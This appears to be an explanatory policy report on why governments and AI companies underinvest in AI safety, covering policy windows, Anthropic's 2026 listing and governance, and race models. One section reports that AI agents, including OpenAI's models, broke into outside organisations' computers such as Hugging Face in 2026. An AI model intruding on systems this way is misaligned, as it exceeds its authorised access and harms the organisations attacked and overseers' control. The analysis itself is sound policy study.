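A disaster can break this pattern for a while. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments act when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, someone has a solution ready, and the political situation favours it. He called this opportunity a policy window. It may close within months, so people who wait for a disaster before drafting a law may be too late.

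A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda and can give lawmakers a chance to act on it. In 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had argued for about fifteen years over who should pay for oil spills, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act within seventeen months of the accident.

A disaster draws attention to a problem, but someone still has to argue for a particular solution. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, compared several kinds of disaster in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that earthquakes led Congress to discuss prevention more than hurricanes did. He attributed this partly to seismologists and engineers, who had organised to press for better buildings and research. No equally strong group of experts had formed around hurricanes.

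California's experience with floods shows how a focusing event works. In January 2005, state officials warned that old levees in the Central Valley were dangerous, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 per cent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. Support was 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect. A disaster in another state had apparently persuaded voters, partly because recent examples are easy to recall.

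Concern can also disappear quickly. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents said repairing the levees, pumps and flood walls should be one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions were slightly different, and some repairs had been made, but a fall that large is hard to explain by wording. The city had a similar experience after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The government began to improve the levees, but the expected completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

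### Pandemic money after SARS, Ebola and Covid

Pandemic funding has repeatedly risen after an outbreak and fallen once the outbreak ended. After SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2003, scientists began work on vaccines, but most of the interest faded when the disease disappeared. Peter Hotez and his colleagues in Texas had a candidate vaccine ready by 2016 but could not find the money to test it on people. The vaccine might not have worked against Covid-19, which is caused by a related virus, but human trials would have given researchers a head start.

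In December 2014, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa reached the United States, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money. Part of it helped poorer countries detect outbreaks. By early 2018, that money was running out, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention planned to scale back its work in 39 of 49 countries. The White House also dissolved the office for global health security that it had set up after the epidemic and gave its duties to other staff.

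After Covid-19 had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, the Biden administration proposed in September 2021 to spend about $65 billion over the following decade on vaccines, tests and other preparations. Congress had already committed more than $4 trillion to relief, but it never approved most of this plan. Much of the relief arrived as cheques, which fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward governments for relief payments but not for preparation.

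Some of what governments build after an epidemic lasts. Norway, India and several foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations in 2017 because the world had lacked an Ebola vaccine. In January 2020 it was already paying for work on Covid vaccines, including Moderna's. It had its own staff and several donors, so its work did not depend on one parliament's continued concern about Ebola. An AI safety institution of this kind would be harder to cut than a yearly budget.

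### Did the intrusions of 2026 lead to new laws?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The intrusions killed nobody, but they were sudden and public, and suggested that people might lose control of more capable systems. Companies paused some of their work, and politicians who had given little attention to AI safety began to discuss it.

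To see what the intrusions changed, it helps to know which measures governments had already adopted and which can be enforced.

| Measure | Before or after the intrusions? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Before: signed in September 2025 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Before: signed in December 2025, effective January 2027 | Yes |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Before: adopted in 2024, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Yes |
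| White House accord | After: September 2026 | No |
| US–China channel on AI incidents | After: September 2026 | No, an agreement to communicate |
| Federal bills on the safety of advanced models | Both: one introduced in June 2026, Senate talks in September | Not law by early December |

The binding measures in the table would exist even if the intrusions had never happened. The EU's powers are the strongest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The EU had set the August 2026 date two years earlier, so the powers were not a response to the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks before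 they took effect.

The White House accord followed the intrusions. Trump signed it in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He described his approach as "self-policing". The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety and allows for later regulation, but it is voluntary, so a company that ignored it might be embarrassed but would not break any law.

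The channel with China came out of a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping the same month. The two governments agreed to communicate about AI incidents and to hold a wider dialogue. This could help if an AI system attacked targets in one country from computers in the other, since officials would know whom to call. But the agreement does not limit what either country's companies may build.

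After the intrusions, members of Congress held talks but passed no law. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes negotiations in September between the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. Sources told Semafor that the main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI would get out of control. If they were right, one employee's warning did more to start the talks than the intrusions did, though the intrusions may have made senators more willing to believe him.

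The talks came too late for the sitting Congress to act before the elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus there in mid-September, while Trump still opposed regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for legislation before the vote "essentially shut". In Kingdon's terms, lawmakers had recognised a problem and had proposals ready, including a bill the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, but the politics did not yet favour them.

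The elections changed the politics of AI considerably. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. In one exit poll, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because that question combined AI with data centres, voters worried only about their electricity bills could have given the same answer as voters worried about human extinction.

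Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Some incoming committee leaders, who may care about AI safety as much as anyone, have also lobbied against a special House committee on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees and reduce their influence.

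Congress moved faster on data centres. On 9 November, less than a week after the elections, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would speed up federal permits and address the effect of data centres on household electricity costs. Members of both parties hear constituents complain about these costs, but few hear from anyone harmed by an escaped AI agent.

The intrusions may have had an effect even though there was no federal safety law by early December. Less than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, and the Oil Pollution Act took more than three times as long to pass after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though Congress had been working on the problem since the 1970s. AP still expects a law to be hard to pass in 2027, because Congress works slowly, the technology changes quickly, and Trump objects to anything that might hold the industry back. The problem has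 also done voters very little harm so far, and another quiet summer could make it seem even less serious.

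## Do shareholders push AI companies to put short-term profit before safety?

A safety test costs money this quarter and may delay a product, while its benefit is an accident that never happens. If shareholders judge managers by this quarter's profit, a manager may skip a test that would have been worth its cost to the shareholders themselves. This is short-termism, which means choosing an earlier, smaller gain over a later, larger one because the earlier one rewards the decision-maker more. Critics feared that this would happen at Anthropic after it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026.

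### Why managers cut what investors cannot see

The economist Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) that managers may cut useful research to make their company's profits look better, even when investors know that managers do this. One might expect investors' knowledge to deter such cuts, since a company's share price should fall if investors notice them.

Suppose managers in an industry usually add $10 million to yearly profits by cutting research that outsiders can't see. Investors know this, so when a company reports $100 million, they treat it as $90 million. If a manager makes no cuts and reports $90 million, investors will treat it as $80 million, because they can't tell that she made no cuts. She therefore makes the cuts too. Investors are not fooled, but every company loses the later profits that the research would have brought.

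A simplified version of the model shows how far the cuts go. Let b be the amount a manager cuts, and c(b) the later profit this destroys. Each extra dollar of reported profit raises the company's market value by m dollars, because investors take it partly as a sign of lasting strength. If the manager gives a weight of π to today's share price and 1 − π to the company's long-term value, she keeps cutting until

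π·m = (1 − π)·[c′(b) − 1]

Here c′(b) is the later profit lost from the last dollar cut. If π is 0.2 and m is 2, then c′(b) is 1.5, so she will cut research until the last dollar saved costs the company $1.50 later. If she cared only about long-term value, she would stop when it cost $1.

Safety work fits this model well. Anthropic's accounts do not separate safety from other research, so outsiders could not see a cut in safety spending, and any damage from one might take years to appear. Enforcing safety rules raises a similar problem. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express (2026). That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have done nothing dangerous, but a company that investigated violations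 more slowly would report higher revenue, and investors would find it hard to tell why.

The model covers only work that would have paid off for the company in the end, not tests that benefit only outsiders.

### Evidence from executives and companies

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a study published in 2005. Eighty per cent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to avoid missing an earnings target, and 55 per cent said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's long-term value. Seventy-eight per cent would give up some value to make profits smoother from year to year, though only 2 per cent would give up a large amount.

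These answers are fairly credible, because executives have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to harm their own companies. But the choices were hypothetical, most of the executives surveyed did not reply, and those who did described mostly small sacrifices.

John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) compared investment by listed American companies with investment by private ones of similar size in the same industries between 2001 and 2011. Private companies usually have few owners, who often run the business themselves and have no daily share price to worry about. The private companies invested an average of 6.8 per cent of their assets each year, compared with 3.7 per cent for the listed companies. They also responded more strongly when business opportunities improved, especially in industries where share prices react sharply to earnings news, as Stein's model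 implies.

However, this study measured investment in things like buildings and equipment, and safety research is more like R&D. Naomi Feldman and colleagues made a similar comparison using tax returns in 2021 and found that listed companies invested more than private ones, particularly in R&D.

Shai Bernstein (2015) studied how going public affects companies' research. He compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so but withdrew, and used swings in the stock market after they filed to separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies. After listing, companies produced less influential patents, judged by how often later patents cited them, and many of their best inventors left. But listed companies also hired new inventors and bought other companies' inventions. An AI company might similarly be able to replace safety researchers who left, if enough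 good ones were available.

### Why some economists doubt that short-termism matters much

The law professor Mark Roe argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that stock markets do not make the whole economy short-sighted. American companies' spending on R&D has risen, and investors give some of their highest valuations to technology companies that spend heavily on it. Even if some listed companies turn down good long-term projects, private companies and venture capital funds can take them up.

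Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, makes a similar point about profits. Critics have accused American companies of short-termism since around 1980. If the critics had been right, the companies would have run out of good investments long ago and their profits would have fallen, but profits have been close to record levels. Venture capital funds should also have earned exceptional returns from the projects that listed companies ignored, but Kaplan found that on average they had not.

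Another legal scholar, Lucian Bebchuk, doubts that protecting managers from shareholders helps a company in the long run. Managers who don't have to listen to anyone may waste money or ignore problems. With Alon Brav and Wei Jiang, Bebchuk studied about 2,000 campaigns between 1994 and 2007 in which hedge funds bought shares in a company and demanded changes. They followed the companies for five years and found that performance tended to improve, with no sign of the later decline that critics expect when these funds raise the share price quickly.

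This evidence makes it hard to blame shareholders for a general shortage of investment, but it is less reassuring about AI safety. If companies neglected a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of disaster, their profits would probably look excellent for decades, so Kaplan's test would not detect the neglect. Roe's point about other companies also applies better to factories than to safety. A private company can build a profitable factory that a listed company declines to build, but it can't test a rival's unreleased model without the rival's permission.

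### Patience with chips

Investors have been very patient with AI companies in some ways. They have financed hundreds of billions of dollars of data centres that may take years to pay for themselves. Investors who cared only about the next quarter's profits would also not pay so much for Anthropic's shares, which were priced at about 40 times the company's sales over the previous 12 months on the day after its listing. An investment manager quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) said that this price "assumes years of rapid growth".

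Stein's model can explain how investors could be patient about spending on chips and still cause companies to neglect safety. A company reports its spending on data centres, and investors can count the chips and estimate what they will earn, so the company can spend heavily without looking weak. Investors can't give it the same credit for safety research if they can't see how much it does or how good the research is.

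A simpler explanation is that investors expect to make money from chips but not from safety. Reliable public figures on safety spending would help show which explanation is right. If investors value safety but can't see it, companies that published audited figures should be able to spend more on safety without their share prices falling. If investors see little profit in safety, better figures would make no difference or might even lead them to object to the spending.

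Shareholders may also be losing patience. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reports that Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50 but closed at $81.91 on 24 November. The fall came during a wider sell-off of technology shares, and none of these reports connects it to a safety decision.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares, explains that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic warned that this structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests" (quoted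 in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Investors who read this before buying shares would have little reason to be surprised if the company delayed a model.

But the filing also showed how expensive a delay could be. Anthropic said that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which adds that more than 80 per cent of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, so these models would have brought in about $4.5 billion a month. If they had arrived a month late, many customers would have used older models in the meantime, but losing even a tenth of that month's money would have cost Anthropic $450 million, well over half of what its safety compute seems to cost in a year.

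Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that safety research also competes with model development for resources. But these figures suggest that the company may find it harder to decide when to release a model than how much to spend on safety.

The company also wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people within Anthropic share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Fortune). The filing describes risks of all kinds on 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX's listing (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these pages are weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave. According to the newsletter thezvi, the filing played down both the danger and the company's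 willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The warnings did not seem to deter investors. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had said that investors would demand a large discount if the industry's safety claims were true, according to Hürriyet Daily News. But demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise both the price and the number of shares it sold. Investors may not have believed the warnings, but they also have a financial reason to ignore the worst of them. If AI killed everyone, shares in Anthropic would be worth no less than government bonds or cash, so selling them would give an investor no protection. Investors have more financial reason to worry about smaller disasters, because a lawsuit or a ban could ruin one company and leave their other investments intact.

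### Who controls Anthropic?

Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders. The company has five classes of shares, and four of them matter most for who decides.

| Who holds the votes | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Public shareholders (Class A) | Cast one vote per share, with less than half of the total between them |
| The seven co-founders (Class F) | Cast 50.1% of the votes on general matters, through a single share |
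| The Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elect and remove a majority of the directors |
| Other employees (Class E) | Vote on certain limited matters |

*Source: Anthropic.*

The seven founders decide by majority how to use their special share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders still at the company falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

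Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect the company's purpose. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company looks for people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). It would have to appoint directors willing to do so. Thezvi considers the trust a competent governance body, though not one that specialises in AI safety.

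The trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders in effect choose the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a powerful model for further tests. Dissolving the trust would be difficult if even one founder sided with the trustees, because the founders must be unanimous. Public shareholders cannot remove the trust without the founders.

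### What happens to public benefit corporations after they list?

Directors of an ordinary American company have a lot of freedom to spend money on safety, as long as they can argue that it will help the company in the long run. Their duties to everyone else are much weaker. In 2024, a Delaware court dismissed a shareholder's claim that Meta's directors should consider the harm its business did to other companies he owned shares in. The judge held that they had to consider the value of Meta itself.

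Directors of a public benefit corporation may give up profit for the public's sake, but outsiders cannot make them do it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a listed company for failing to balance its duties, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A wealthy person worried about AI could buy enough shares to sue Anthropic, but someone harmed by one of its models could not use this law without also holding that many shares.

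Nobody knows how well public benefit corporation status protects a company as valuable as Anthropic. Few such companies are on the stock market, and those that are tend to be far smaller (WPXI). They include the glasses company Warby Parker and the online education company Coursera, neither of which has had to choose between giving up a large part of its revenue and risking a global disaster.

Two other companies with a social mission had trouble with impatient investors. The online craft market Etsy went public in 2015 as a certified B Corp, a voluntary label for companies that meet social and environmental standards. In 2017, after investors complained about its costs and growth, the board replaced the chief executive and cut staff. Etsy later gave up its certification rather than become a public benefit corporation, as the label required. The French food company Danone adopted a similar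 legal status in 2020, with more than 99 per cent of votes in favour. Less than a year later, after investment funds criticised the company's results, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had promoted the change, though Danone kept the legal status.

Unlike Etsy and Danone, Anthropic has founders with a majority of votes, so the same thing could not easily happen there. Its investors would have to influence the founders in other ways.

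### How investors can apply pressure without votes

Shareholders can put pressure on a company by selling their shares, even if they cannot outvote its founder. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta. In October 2022, the investor Brad Gerstner published an open letter urging him to cut jobs and spend less on virtual reality. Later that week, Meta reported poor results and its shares fell by about a quarter in one day. Two weeks later, the company cut 11,000 jobs. But Zuckerberg kept spending heavily on virtual reality, the project he cared about most. Anthropic's founders could likewise protect safety from shareholder pressure if they care about it most.

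They have a lot to lose from a falling share price. NPR reported that each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion and that the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its equity. That averages about $44 million per employee, although some must own far more than others. If a decision to delay a model lowered the share price by 10 per cent, each founder would lose at least $2 billion on paper.

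The founders have also made a voluntary pledge to give away 80 per cent of their equity. They would therefore gain less personally from a higher share price, but the causes they support would still receive more.

Employees may also think about when they can sell their shares. Anthropic let some of them sell part of their holdings on the first day and tied later sales to its earnings announcements, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. In Stein's model, people who are about to sell care more about today's price, so they have a larger π. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017) found evidence of this among chief executives. Their companies increased investment more slowly in quarters when more of the executive's shares were due to vest. The effect was small on average, and most of Anthropic's staff have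 much less influence over spending than a chief executive.

Staff can still be powerful when they act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed the board to take him back, and he returned within days. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that depended on the company's future. They may also have been loyal to Altman or angry that the board explained so little. A researcher who wrote a paper on such episodes told Fortune (2026) that the dismissal had harmed safety overall, because the directors who cared about it lost their seats.

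Investors can also demand changes before they provide more money. In 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could reduce this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. SoftBank had no power to vote out the non-profit's directors, but this condition still gave it influence. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October.

Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of money. It had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its listing raised record sums. But by the end of September it had committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic can cancel some of these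 contracts, but it must pay for others even if customers use Claude less than it expects. If revenue grew too slowly, it would have to raise the rest from lenders or shareholders.

A company in that position can keep its voting structure and still pay heavily for capital. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic with the New York Times, whose controlling family elects most of the board. In 2009, when its advertising revenue was falling, the newspaper borrowed $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim at 14 per cent interest. The family kept control, but a company with hundreds of billions of dollars of commitments might find that harder.

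Anthropic made most of these commitments while it was still private, so the pressure to earn enough to pay for them doesn't come only from the new shareholders.

### Anthropic's answer to its critics

Amodei says the listing will make Anthropic better able to resist pressure by strengthening its finances. On the day of the listing, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and said the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". Anthropic also argues that its success can encourage rivals to compete on safety.

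Anthropic's record before the listing gives him some support. The company delayed the first stage of training an advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft, according to The Indian Express. This was a safety measure, because a stolen model could be dangerous. But it also protected the company's most valuable asset, so a business that cared only about profit might have done the same.

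Critics doubt that Anthropic's culture will survive. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that it had sometimes struggled to preserve its concern for safety as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that so much new wealth could also change how staff think about the stakes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". His criticism is about more than shareholders, since some opponents think Anthropic should not be building such powerful systems at all.

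The Los Angeles Times column compares Anthropic's stated purpose with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Regulators accused Google of privacy violations within eight years of going public, although its founders had kept voting control. The comparison is a fair warning against relying on mission statements, but it doesn't show that shareholders caused the alleged violations.

So far, nobody outside Anthropic has seen how it handles a serious conflict between safety and its share price. A good test would be whether it holds back a finished model that a rival is about to match, especially just before an earnings announcement.

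### Does staying private help?

In its October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the limit on how much investors could earn. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors, and its safety committee can veto decisions on safety. Under an agreement with the attorney general of California, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests. But the academic quoted in Fortune thinks the new directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, whose legal powers did not keep them in their posts.

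OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, but in September it postponed the listing until 2027. Altman cited safety concerns. If he believes that a listing would make it harder to be careful, that is notable evidence, because he would gain from going public. However, Yeni Şafak reports that the company also wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in September that slower releases would not hurt the company's business or revenue growth. She had an obvious reason to reassure investors, and Anthropic's dependence on new models suggests that a long delay could be costly, at least if competitors did not slow down too.

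Google and Meta are listed companies with no public benefit purpose, although their founders control most of the votes. Their advertising profits have made them less dependent on investors than a young laboratory is. Google's shares still lost about $100 billion in value on one day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual mistake. Investors were worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, but their reaction also punished a careless launch. Investors can therefore give a company reason to avoid mistakes that are easy to see, but they give it much less reason to prevent a danger that has not appeared yet.

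Founder control can also protect a company from shareholders who want it to be more careful. Activist investors tried for years to raise concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter. With more votes, shareholders might have forced it to act earlier, though many large investors cared more about its profits.

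Private AI companies do not consistently have better safety practices than listed ones, so a stock-market listing is probably not the main cause of weak safety work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies' safety practices in July 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI, both private, received a C+ and a C, while Google DeepMind got a C− and Meta a D. But Elon Musk's xAI, also private at the time, got a D too. OpenAI also put other work ahead of safety without pressure from public shareholders. It was private and controlled by a non-profit when it failed to give its superintelligence safety team the compute it had promised.

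## Would patient companies still spend too little on safety?

Suppose an AI company's owners and managers valued a profit in 2056 as much as one today. The company would no longer skip a safety test because it took ten years to pay for itself. But it might still spend too little on safety, because rivals can copy what it learns and may overtake it while it is being careful.

### Safety discoveries that rivals can copy

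Suppose a company could develop a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users. The research would cost $300 million, and the method could save each of the five leading AI companies $100 million in losses. It would be worth $500 million to the industry, but only $100 million to the company that paid for it if the others copied it for free. Even a company willing to wait years for the benefits would lose $200 million by funding the research.

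Knowledge of this kind is a public good. In Parson's formula, with *a* equal to 1, five equal companies that shared all the benefit would together spend about 45 per cent of the amount that would be best for them as a group. Their spending would fall even further short of what would be best for society, because the public gets much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe.

A company often has good reason to publish a safety method it has already found, but much less reason to pay for the research in the first place. If it kept the method secret or sold it, rivals might run avoidable risks, and a disaster at one of them could harm everyone, including the company itself. In 2022, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which describes a way to train a model to criticise and correct its own answers using written principles. Competitors could use the idea without paying, but Anthropic may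 still have come out ahead, since the method improved its own products and such papers help a company recruit researchers.

Copying is less of a problem for routine precautions. A company that tests its own model for dangerous behaviour learns mostly about that model, so there is little for rivals to copy. The company may still skip the test because a rival could release its model first.

### A race between two teams

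*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

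A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. If one team cuts its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.7, or about 0.42. The other team then has a reason to cut its safety too. The cuts end when both teams reach 0.5, because a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24. At that point the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5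 if both were completely safe.

For n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(e·n)

or zero if µ is at least e·n. A higher µ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Enmity also makes a large difference. If e falls from 1 to 0.5 in the example, two teams take no risk at all, though five teams would still have a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

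Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

*Chance of disaster with µ and e equal to 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

If the leading team knows it is ahead by 0.2, it will choose a safety level of only 0.2. If it chose 0.3, the rival could win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat. Two evenly matched teams would take almost no precautions.

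Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

These teams don't discount the future, so impatience can't explain their carelessness. They are careless because there is a single large prize and because each team chooses its safety level once, with no way to reward a rival for being careful.

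### Would a worse disaster slow the race?

One might expect companies to slow down if the possible disaster were large enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not. Two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI works and earns that player V. Otherwise, both players lose D. If the second player gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

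first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Suppose π is 0.9, V is $5 trillion, D is $100 trillion and I is $100 billion. The first player expects to lose $5.6 trillion and the second to lose $10 trillion, so each would rather go first. If D doubles, the expected losses are $15.6 trillion and $20 trillion, and going first is still better by $4.4 trillion. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss.

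This assumes the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting persuaded the rival to wait too, both players would get zero, which is better than losing $5.6 trillion. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable when the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes players who have not started racing. The distinction is fair, but players already racing can also change their minds, especially if they can see what their rivals are doing.

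A company that thinks its AI is safer than its rivals' has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has a 90 per cent chance of working and its rival's only 80 per cent, going first lowers the expected loss from a disaster by $10 trillion. The worse the disaster would be, the more reason it has to race. Tan thinks the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all reasoned this way, though at most one of them can be right that their own company is the safest.

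In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, they put more of the total into speed, and the risk rises. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a company would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win.

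In the same model, when there are only a few companies, giving each of them more resources can make AGI safer, even though it arrives sooner. A government might therefore encourage AI companies to merge and then support them. But a single very powerful company could create a different danger if nobody could check its power.

In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. The danger in that model comes from having at least two, and additional ones make everyone less reckless. So we can't tell from theory alone whether another competitor would make AI more dangerous.

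### Would companies stop if their rivals did?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and examines why such an agreement is difficult.

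In their model, two companies improve their technology until each decides to stop for good. A disaster happens if the leading company crosses an unknown threshold. A company that stops can still earn money from what it has already built. It gains from continuing as long as

percentage rise in profits > chance of disaster

over the same short period. If another month of development would raise profits by 2 per cent and carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the company continues. If the chance of disaster is 3 per cent, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. The discount rate cancels out of this comparison, so a more patient company would not want to stop any earlier.

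If both companies can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, they will stop by the time the risk outweighs the extra profit. But if they find out too slowly, each may keep going because the other does, until a disaster happens. A company also has no reason to stop if it thinks its rival probably never will. Faster detection usually helps, but when each company has moderate trust that the other will stop, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

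This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information increases the risk, because the two models concern different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, so the leader knows how far it must cut its safety level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn whether a rival has stopped, so they can respond by stopping too. A monitoring system for AI companies might therefore do most good if it revealed who had paused but kept technical progress confidential.

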